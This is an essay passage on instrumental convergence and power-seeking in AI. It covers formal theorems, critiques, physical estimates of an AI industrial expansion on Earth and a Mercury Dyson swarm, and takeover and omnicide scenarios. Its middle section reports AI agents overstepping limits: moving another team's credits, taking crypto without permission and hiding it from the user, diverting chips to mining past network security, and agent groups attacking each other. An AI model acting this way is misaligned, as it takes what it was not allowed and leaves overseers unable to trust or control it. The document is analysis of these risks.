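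An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent often won't leave such a region alone.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it borrows and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later return it with a surplus. The first theorem covers a region the agent doesn't care about. If the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with the agent's best plan for everywhere else, at least one of the agent's best overall plans takes it. This result is weak because an equally good plan may leave the region alone. Under a stronger theorem, every best plan takes the region's resources if they would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. A third theorem covers an agent that cares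 about the region a little. It will still take the resources if they are worth more to it elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing the region.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy world in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent likes 1s. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, but burning permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

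Suppose people live in a region marked 0110, which the agent doesn't care about, and the only other region is marked 0000. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two cells in the other region to turn the remaining two into 1s. If it burns the people's four cells instead, it can turn all four cells in the other region into 1s, so it burns them.

Suppose the agent also puts some value on finding the people's region exactly as it was. Burning the region gains it two 1s, so it will still burn the region if it values it at one, but not if it values it at three. This is close to the settlers' arithmetic, except that fighting has no cost here and the agent's choice depends on its own preferences, whereas soldiers and taxes influenced the choice of the Cherokee's neighbours.

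An agent that cares about the people's region in the wrong way will still destroy what they value there. Suppose the people want 0110, but the agent prefers 1s everywhere. It will turn some of their 0s into 1s and burn the others for energy, leaving at most one 0, so the people lose the pattern they wanted.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer a claim they attribute to Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. They reply, as Soares also does in his essay, that an agent can take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere. Anyone arguing that it would leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields.

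They consider this implausible. By their figures, each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy. About ten days of sunlight would therefore provide as much energy as burning everything that grows on the same ground. This suggests that an AI planning to stay longer than that would want people's land more than their atoms, much as settlers wanted the soil more than the forest. But the figures cover only the energy available, not the effort needed to collect it or what else the AI could do with that effort.

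The agent's task is also easier in the model than it would be in reality. The agent always finds the best plan, which would require near-perfect knowledge of physics and unlimited computation. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by delaying. It also exists outside its world, where nothing can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of these simplifications, and they call the mathematics easy.

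The assumption that matters most for Earth, that extra resources can never leave an AI worse off, may not hold in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that having more options cannot lower the best result available to an agent, as long as gaining them uses up nothing and leaves the old options intact. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke people or other AIs, so the proof supports only the conclusion that resources are useful for some goals in some environments.

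### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked a broader question: how many of the goals an agent could have are best pursued by seeking power? They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The paper contains the best-known theorems in this area.

A fork in a corridor illustrates the idea. The left branch leads to room A, and the right branch leads to a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. The agent can end up in only one room, and nobody knows which it would like best. For every goal that ranks A first, there are three others that are identical except that A has swapped places in the ranking with B, C or D. Under all three, the agent should turn right. So right is the best choice for three-quarters of the goals, because more rooms lie that way. In this framework, dying or being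 switched off is like the left branch, which leads to only one room, and under most goals the agent should avoid it.

The theorems assume an agent that always makes the best choice for its goal, in a world with a finite number of states. They also require a certain kind of symmetry between the outcomes, like the swaps between rooms. Even then, seeking power is not always the best choice. An appendix gives an example in which one move leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's scale, but is no more likely to be the best move.

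The three-quarters figure is the share of possible goals that favour expansion. It is the probability that an AI would have such a goal only if every goal is equally likely, and developers do not choose goals at random. Companies train AI systems on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, which could make such goals either rarer or more common in AI systems than they are among all possible goals.

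### Would real AIs be like this?

Nobody has built an AI that always finds the best plan, and a system trained to behave in certain ways may not consistently pursue any one goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up from 2022, partly addresses this objection by dropping the requirement that agents choose perfectly. It requires only that changing some setting inside the agent could redirect it towards different outcomes. Many ways of making decisions have this property, including any that depends only on the expected value of outcomes.

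Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply more simply that if a perfect planner would find some way to strip a region, a powerful system that plans roughly as well would probably do it too, once it worked out how. They concede that they can't predict from their model when a less capable system would start. They also assume that the system is trying to get as much of something as it can, which is the point in dispute.

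In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the conclusion follows even for ideally rational agents. He too imagines an AI with randomly selected desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires, but he does not think we should consider it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources, since a random desire could be for a world in which the AI owns nothing. But instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position to act later, and critics say Gallow's models leave out actions of that kind. This is a serious omission, since resources are useful mainly because an agent can gather them now and decide later how to use them.

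A better objection is about degree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse: that many intelligent agents would pursue things like money and power, and that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money sometimes, but very few try to take over a country, so evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the second.

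Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. This matters here because whether taking the Earth promotes an AI's goal can depend on the alternative. Taking the Earth might greatly raise the AI's chance of success compared with doing nothing, but hardly raise it compared with spending the same effort on an asteroid.

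So it is quite possible that most AIs would have bounded goals, or would want only modest amounts. But there may be many AIs, and it might take only one expander to cause trouble. If each of twenty AIs had an independent 5% chance of having a goal that creates unlimited demand, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. (AIs trained in similar ways would probably not be independent, which makes it more likely that either many of them are expanders or none are.)

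If most AIs were content with what they had but one kept expanding, that one's share of resources would not stay small. Suppose nineteen AIs have ten units of resources each and never seek more, while a twentieth starts with ten and doubles its holdings every year. After five years it has 320 units and the others have 190 between them. The contented majority could protect people only if they noticed this and were willing to stop it, and an AI that wants nothing more for itself may not care what another one takes.

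### What AI agents have taken so far

Some evidence has come from real systems since 2025, mostly from language model agents that run programs and carry out tasks with little supervision. They are far less powerful than the superintelligence in these arguments, and most of their tasks are small.

The most careful test, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent is supposed to reduce usage and ask for an extension, but it could also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job to the company's AI chips before a deadline and could use someone else's higher-priority account. Other shortcuts involved overriding maintenance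 or shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, which varied details such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether the official procedure worked. Each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models did so in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. They included the budget task but not borrowing the higher-priority account.

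Whether agents needed the shortcut had the largest effect on whether they took it. They took it in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if it was useless for the task than if it was useful. An agent that valued credits or computing power for their own sake would presumably have taken the shortcut even when it didn't help with the task.

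In one run, for example, the model GLM-5.1 had cut the cloud service's usage as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short, so it took 500 from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Developers have reported similar behaviour outside such tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a GPT-5.6 Sol coding agent had run out of the currency it needed to pay transaction fees. The currency was a worthless kind that programmers use for testing. The agent took some without permission from an account that had enough, finished its task and did not tell its user what it had done. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 also says the model goes beyond what users intend more often than its predecessor.

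Sometimes an agent gets far more than it needs. In May 2026 an agent asked to scan a hobbyist computer network rented five large cloud servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in a day. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) says a server costing five to ten dollars a month could have done the job. Nobody had set a spending limit, and the operator had to ask for donations. The agent may have misjudged how much computing the job needed, or it may have acted like Bostrom's paperclip inspector, since the servers cost it nothing. Both explain the bill equally well.

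AI agents have also fought over a place to work. Anthropic had three groups of Claude agents convert the same software into three different programming languages on one shared machine. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes how the groups began attacking each other to win the workspace. Like farmers and hunters in one valley, the groups needed the same place for incompatible uses, which was enough to cause conflict even if none of them wanted territory in general.

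This evidence supports the more modest claim of instrumental convergence, that some agents will take resources belonging to someone else if a task requires them, even when the rules forbid it and nobody has suggested it. It is much weaker evidence about how much an AI would want, because these agents had small tasks with definite endings and so needed little. The same habit in a system with an open-ended goal would lead to much larger demands, but nobody has tested this on a system able to obtain that much.

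In one incident, though, an AI agent took computing power that its tasks did not require. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built the agent, ROME, reports that during training it diverted some of the team's AI chips to mining cryptocurrency and got around some of the network's security, without being instructed to do either. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to the agent by matching the times of the alerts to their own records.

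This is the closest case so far to an AI acquiring money for no assigned purpose. The team may be right to call such events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, but they do not say how often the mining happened, and there is no sign that the agent planned to use the proceeds. It had learned from text and code, some of it presumably about mining cryptocurrency, and training encourages an agent to try things. If it had stumbled into a familiar routine, the records would look much the same as if it had wanted money.

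In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulation, with instructions that described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal. The world was a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

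In the harshest setup, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per model. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, which suggests that the models were partly acting out the kind of story the instructions implied.

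Masumori and Ikegami read their results as a sign that training on human text gives models something like a survival instinct. If so, an AI might pick up a desire for resources from that text, without reasoning that resources would help it achieve its goals. But the agents in the simulation had bodies that got hungry and died if they did not eat, so the results are a poor guide to what an AI without a body would want.

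A version of the simulation with plenty of energy bears more directly on how much is enough. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had plenty and could not reproduce any further. Those running on GPT-4o kept exploring the grid, though they had no need to. The two models behaved differently despite coming from the same company and having the same instructions, although exploring is not the same as taking resources.

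## What would an expanding AI economy on Earth do to the people living there?

AIs that wanted a lot of energy and metal could make Earth unliveable without deciding to take anyone's home. Mines, factories and power plants change the land, the air and eventually the temperature, and people depend on all of these. If such an economy grew fast enough, it could harm people even in places the AIs had no use for.

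Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which an expanding AI economy kills nearly everyone. Robots gradually take over almost all work and become the main customers for what other robots make. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Pollution builds up that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. Food runs short, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. The robots also kill some people deliberately, because they treat those who rebel as pests.

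Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests for the land (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It), they write that the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end".

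AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, AIs spread factories and solar panels across the prairies and ice caps, building around people for a few months. Then they decide that people are in the way and kill nearly all of them with biological weapons. People die in a deliberate attack motivated by industrial expansion, rather than from the expansion itself.

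How soon an economy like this would hurt people depends mostly on how fast it grows and what it runs on.

### How fast could AI-run industry grow?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls very rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by the physicist Damon Binder, gives one of the most detailed estimates of its speed. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the machines and buildings each one needs. He assumed that robots and AIs did all the work but that technology otherwise stayed the same, then calculated how quickly factories could build more factories if everything they made went into expansion.

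After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, Binder found that this economy could double in nine months if its plants never stopped, or in 1.2 years if they ran as hard as they would in a national emergency. If some of the output went to consumption, doubling would take roughly one to two years. These figures apply to an economy that already consists largely of mines, steelworks and machine factories. Binder expects the United States would need several years to build such an economy.

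Better technology might make growth much faster. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a solar panel to last only a year, made of thin plastic film that machines roll out over the ground. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Once he includes the factories and the delays, he thinks the energy supply could double in about 16 days. He is less sure about the rest of the economy, because robots and computer chips need long supply chains that could slow everything else down. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

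Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that AI will not automate all work, which may be right but is a claim about technology. A commenter on Part 1 thought that chip production could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This criticism seems fair, because nobody has ever run an economy without human workers, and a calculation of how fast factories could multiply leaves out wars, sabotage and bad planning.

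Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't want a new car every other day. The reply was a thought experiment about landing on an alien planet and building automated factories among some unimportant "native critters". The factories could double every month whether or not the critters wanted anything from them. If the critters lived on top of something useful, the newcomers could pay them for it, trick them, push them out or kill them. The question was about a world in which humans keep control, and it is a good one in that case. After a takeover, AIs could build for their own purposes and would not need human customers.

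Yearly doubling is a reasonable test case because it is close to Binder's estimate for existing technology. If the whole economy's energy use doubled every year from today's level, solar farms would need as much land as the world's crops after about three years. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would do severe damage after about six years, and waste heat would threaten people's survival after nine or ten. An economy that began with 1% of humanity's energy use would reach each of these points six or seven years later. An AI could burn plants and animals for fuel at any time, but it would gain little from doing so.

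### Covering the land

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, averaged over the year. Suppose solar farms produce 10 watts per square metre of ground, allowing for night, clouds and the gaps between panels. Supplying that much power would take 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. If energy use doubled three times, the farms would need 16 million square kilometres, about the area of all the world's cropland. After six doublings they would need 128 million, or 86% of the land on Earth.

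Better panels would delay this by a couple of years. Binder expects his plastic film to average 40 watts per square metre in sunny places. By his figures, covering all land with it would supply about 300 times the energy humanity uses now, which is a little over eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher limit for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times the energy the current economy captures. But that is half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs, and to collect it an AI would have to cover almost everything, including the oceans, with panels far more efficient than today's.

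The first solar farms could go where hardly anyone lives. The Sahara is sunnier than most farmland and has room for the first two doublings. But in Binder's design, extending the power line from 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres raises the energy payback time from about 10 days to 28. AIs would therefore have some reason to put panels close to existing mines, ports and factories, or to build new factories in the desert. Cloudy farmland might get some of the protection that Michigan's climate once gave its Native communities, but at this pace the sunnier land would run out within a few years.

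### Carbon and lead

An AI that wanted to grow quickly might start with fossil fuels instead of solar power. Binder calculates that, with today's technology, an economy running on fossil fuels could double in about seven months at best, compared with 17 months for one running on solar panels.

Humanity now burns about 10 billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year. Binder puts the carbon in known reserves of coal, oil and gas at about 1,000 billion tonnes. If the amount burned doubled every year, those reserves would last about six years. By the usual rule of thumb in climate science, burning them would add around 1.6 °C to the warming so far. This would bring famine and flooding to many places but probably wouldn't kill everyone. Deposits that are harder to reach hold at least 7,500 billion tonnes, and an economy still doubling yearly could burn that much in about three more years, with far worse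 results.

Pollution could do serious local harm much earlier. Miners already dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and they have to dig more as the best ores run out. Binder's solar panels are plastic sheets built to last a year, and they contain lead, which harms children's brains even in small amounts. Covering all land with them would take 361 million tonnes of lead, or about 2.4 grams per square metre. The total is nearly four times the world's known lead reserves, so an AI would have a good reason to recycle it. But because it would be recycling to save metal, it might accept losses that poisoned the soil and water people use.

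### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. This heat has little effect at present. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put humanity's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7.

A simple model compares humanity's energy use with the sunlight Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 1.7×10^17 watts over the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, roughly 1.2×10^17 watts. Humanity uses 2×10^13 watts, about one six-thousandth of that. Six doublings of energy use, a 64-fold increase, would bring waste heat to about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Between twelve and thirteen doublings would make the two equal.

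A warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so Earth would have to become about a quarter of 1% hotter to radiate 1% more. Its surface averages 288 degrees above absolute zero, so it would warm by about 0.7 °C. (Starting instead from the colder temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space gives 0.6 °C.) If waste heat is a fraction x of absorbed sunlight, the warming is 288 × [(1 + x)^¼ − 1] °C. The table applies this formula to the danger points that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

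| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years of yearly doubling | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 6 | Extra warming about a quarter as large as the 3 °C or so that burning all fossil reserves would lead to |
| 9% | 6 °C | 9 | Possible collapse of ecosystems worldwide |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10 | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12 | The planet starts to lose its water |
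| 100% | 54 °C | 13 | Survival only in artificial shelters |

The problem grows from modest to deadly in about four years. People who waited for clear signs of harm would have little time left to act, even if they still had the power to.

These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. It would also come later, because the oceans take time to warm. A rough calculation using the top 100 metres of water suggests a delay of a year or two at this pace.

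*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) rightly objects that people would be in trouble long before then. The paper also applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use to all the energy humanity uses. If only data centres' energy use kept growing at 15%, it would take about 40 years to reach humanity's present total. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast from current trends, but it shows how little time exponential growth leaves.

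The heat problem is worst for an economy that runs on nuclear power, or on fusion if anyone makes it work. Solar power can also warm the planet, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb sunlight that would otherwise have gone back to space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) overlooks this when it calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect energy that was already reaching Earth. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 8 or 9 °C of warming if perfectly black panels covered all land, but this is an overestimate because clouds do much of Earth's reflecting and would continue to. People would lose their farmland before panels covered that much land.

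An AI could avoid some of the heat by moving its industry into space, or offset it by reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Whether it did either would depend partly on how the heat affected its own machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth early on, because the economy is still so far from them. Even if this is right, people might still be in danger, since machines can keep working in conditions that would kill a person.

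### Burning the biosphere

Soares argues that an indifferent AI might also burn the living world for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that this would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, though he warns that he is recalling the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. His estimate matches the rough figures in his paper with Benson-Tilsen.

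Biologists estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. That corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter, which would release about 2×10^22 joules if burned. Spread over all the land on Earth, this is about 130 million joules per square metre, or about eight days of sunlight at the average of 16 million joules per square metre per day that reaches the ground. Rainforests hold far more energy per square metre than deserts.

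But this is little energy for an expanding economy. All the energy in the biosphere would meet humanity's current energy needs for about 32 years. If those needs doubled ten times, it would last 11 days. Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun about every two days.

An AI that wanted fuel would also find better sources underground than in living things. Known fossil reserves contain nearly twice as much carbon as all living things, and that carbon is concentrated in thick seams and large reservoirs instead of spread among wet leaves and scattered tree trunks. The AI wouldn't need living things as raw material for its solar panels either. Binder's design needs about 22 billion tonnes of carbon to cover all land, a small fraction of the fossil reserves.

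An AI would gain little from the atoms in human bodies, though Yudkowsky is right that it could use them. Human bodies contain about one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, and burning every human body would power today's economy for about two days.

Even a small gain may be worth taking, especially for an AI in a hurry. But Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, called the energy in the biosphere "a rounding error" next to what an AI could gain by developing as fast as possible without regard for the human habitat. The numbers support his point about the biosphere. He thought the by-products of rapid industry were a much more important danger than the loss of sunlight to a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun.

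According to *Radical Energy Abundance*, solar panels combined with chemical processing are about a thousand times more productive per area than plants. This is another reason for an AI to want the land more than the plants growing on it.

### What data centres use today

Data centres are the closest existing thing to an AI economy. *Avoiding Waste Heat through AI Infrastructure Thermal Integration* reports that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and cites a projection of 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026) expect nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world demand. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments.

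The 415 terawatt-hours that data centres use in a year average out to about 47 billion watts, or 0.2% of all the energy humanity uses. Solar farms that produce 10 watts per square metre could supply this from about 4,700 square kilometres. A large data centre that draws a billion watts typically occupies a few square kilometres, which suggests that all data centres together cover a few hundred. Both areas are small compared with the roughly 48 million square kilometres of farms and pastures.

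A quick calculation suggests that a data centre gives off far too little heat to noticeably warm the land for miles around it. If one drawing 100 million watts spread its heat evenly over a circle six miles in radius, it would add about a third of a watt per square metre. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*, reported on a study that found warming up to six miles away and put the number of people affected at 343 million. The blogger Andy Masley replied that the researchers had almost certainly measured the effect of putting up a building, which changes the surface of the ground whatever happens inside it.

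Data centres therefore give little support to the case for worrying about AI's future land use. Their projected growth to 2030 amounts to doubling about every five years, far slower than in Binder's calculations. People also order these buildings, pay for them and sometimes refuse them planning permission, so their land and energy use reflects what people want from AI and is almost no evidence of what AIs would build if nobody could stop them. The small numbers are no reason for comfort either, since something that doubles every year also starts small.

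### What the settlers' sheep did

Settlers often destroyed other people's food without meaning to. In south-eastern Australia, many Aboriginal people relied on murnong, a daisy with a starchy root that women dug up in large quantities. After settlers brought sheep to what is now Victoria in the 1830s, the sheep ate the leaves and dug out the roots, and within a few years murnong had become scarce across much of the region. In colonial New England, settlers let their pigs roam, and the pigs ate Native people's corn and rooted up their clam beds.

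The shepherds wanted wool, and their sheep ate what was there, so people could starve without the shepherds wanting them to. An AI that put solar panels on farmland could do the same kind of harm with no more malice. On this point the comparison with settlers holds, even if an AI has no interest in people's bodies or in any particular piece of land they own.

But settlers had to live in the places they changed. They needed rain, fertile soil, clean water and summers they could work through, so people could still survive in the country they made. Some Native people who lost their old sources of food kept sheep or cattle, or worked for wages on the new farms.

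Machines also work better in a mild climate, but they can tolerate much more heat than people can. Hot air makes computers harder to cool, and an ordinary silicon solar panel loses about 0.3% to 0.4% of its output for each degree Celsius of warming. At 12 °C of warming, large parts of the world would be too hot for people, but such a panel would still produce about 95% of what it does now.

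## Would an AI expand into space instead?

Machines that can work in air too hot for people can also work in the vacuum of space. Many people find this reassuring, because an AI that wanted matter and energy could get far more of both by leaving Earth. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes a common claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He thinks the claim is wrong, though the numbers behind it are impressive.

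### What lies off Earth

Earth receives less than one watt of every two billion the Sun emits. The Sun shines in every direction, and at Earth's distance, D = 149.6 million km, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πD². Earth has a radius r of 6,371 km, so it intercepts the light falling on a disc of area πr². Its share is therefore (r/2D)², or (6,371 / 299,200,000)², which is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

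Solar panels also work better in space. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a panel in an orbit that is almost always sunlit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. An AI that wanted enough energy would eventually have to leave Earth, because its waste heat would overheat the planet before it used even a billionth of the Sun's output.

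The case is weaker for matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, but nearly all of that is hydrogen and helium, and nobody knows how to mine a star. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and the asteroid belt has only about 0.04% of Earth's mass.

The asteroid belt contains over two billion billion tonnes of material, far more than any early industry could use, and it is already in small pieces with weak gravity. Getting a kilogram to escape Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, about seven times as much as on Mercury. Earth has a lot of material, but it would be an awkward source for anybody building in space.

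### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for using the Sun's output comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They were writing about aliens, and argued that if a civilisation could easily spread between galaxies, it is even stranger that we see no sign that any has. They calculated that launching small self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. They proposed collecting that energy by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

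Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and fairly easy to launch things from. Automated machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the energy to launch rock into space. Other machines would spend five years turning half of that rock into mirrors and generators and putting them in orbit around the Sun. These would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the digging.

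A rough calculation shows how strong this feedback is. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of it becomes useful power, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power can launch 34 kilograms of material a second, at 9 million joules per kilogram. In five years it can launch about 5 million tonnes, enough for about 680 square kilometres of collectors. Each of those square kilometres can then power the launch of enough material for another 680 over the next five years.

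Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance would take about 55 doublings from that first square kilometre. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule implies an average doubling time of seven or eight months, though they don't assume one. They find that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years. Their inputs are too round to justify a figure precise to the day.

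The main published criticism concerns heat. Towards the end, the swarm would be sending a large part of the Sun's power to one small planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's output became heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000.

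The machines would therefore have to limit their power. If half the energy lifts rock and the other half heats the ground, taking the whole planet apart would take about 850 years with the surface kept at 2,000 degrees, or about 50 years at 4,000 degrees. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy lifts rock, which could make the process take up to nine times longer.

But the swarm may not need the whole planet. The 31-year plan allows for mirrors half a millimetre thick, although Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about 500 times thinner, held up by struts, is more likely. If complete collectors weighed a hundredth as much as in the plan, the machines would have to remove only 1% of Mercury, from the top layers. Even at 2,000 degrees, lifting that much would take about 14 years. The machines could also mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread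 out.

The criticism shows that the original design couldn't be built on the original schedule, but not that a swarm must take centuries. Still, nobody has built a self-copying factory, let alone one on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg were asking what physics allows, which is a much easier question than how long the engineering would take.

### When would it get dark?

An AI could build all this without touching Earth and still kill nearly everyone, because the finished swarm would block Earth's sunlight. Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* in reply to people who hope that an AI would mine asteroids instead.

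People would notice little for most of the project. If the collectors were spread evenly and their area doubled every seven months, Earth would lose about 3% of its sunlight three years before the swarm was complete, 9% two years before and 30% one year before. A lasting loss of 3% would eventually cool the planet by about 4 or 5 °C, including the effect of feedbacks such as spreading ice. Because each batch of rock takes five years to process, the worst of the dimming would come after Mercury had disappeared.

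Soares expects Earth to freeze, though the darkness is more certain than the cold. Most of the energy the swarm used would leave as infrared radiation, and some of that would reach Earth. If the swarm used all its energy on the spot and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now. A simple calculation that ignores the atmosphere gives an average temperature of about 5 °C. If the swarm sent a third of its energy elsewhere, for instance to launch probes, the average would be about −22 °C. In either case, plants can't grow on infrared light, so people without artificial food would starve.

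### How big a gap would Earth need?

An AI could leave a gap in the swarm of solar collectors for Earth's sunlight. Whether it would do so depends on its motives and on what it would have to give up. If the Sun were a single point of light, the gap would cover 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. Because Earth moves, a fixed gap would have to be a ring to let sunlight reach Earth all year, and the ring would cover about 4 parts in 100,000 of that sky.

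Those simple figures are much too small for a swarm at Mercury's distance, because the Sun is over a hundred times wider than Earth. Through a ring that narrow, people would see only a thin stripe of the Sun and get less than 1% of their normal daylight. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, the gap at Mercury's distance has to be about 860,000 km across. A gap that size takes up about 14 parts in a million of the sphere at any one moment, and a year-round ring of that width takes up about 0.7%.

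| Swarm design | What Earth needs | Share of the swarm affected |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors that orbit the Sun and can turn | Each turns edge-on while it is in the way | About 14 parts in a million at any moment |
| Collectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight | A fixed ring, open all year | About 0.7% |
| Collectors that orbit the Sun and cannot turn or steer | Carefully timed orbits, or a much thinner swarm | Depends on the layout |
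| A closed swarm that sends artificial daylight to Earth | No gap | At least 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its power |
| A swarm outside Earth's orbit | No gap, but protection from the swarm's heat | Depends on the design |

Ordinary orbiting collectors couldn't stay out of a fixed ring. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so a collector at Mercury's distance would pass through the ring on each trip. Only collectors that hover could avoid it, and they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The collectors in the Mercury plan weigh over two thousand times as much.

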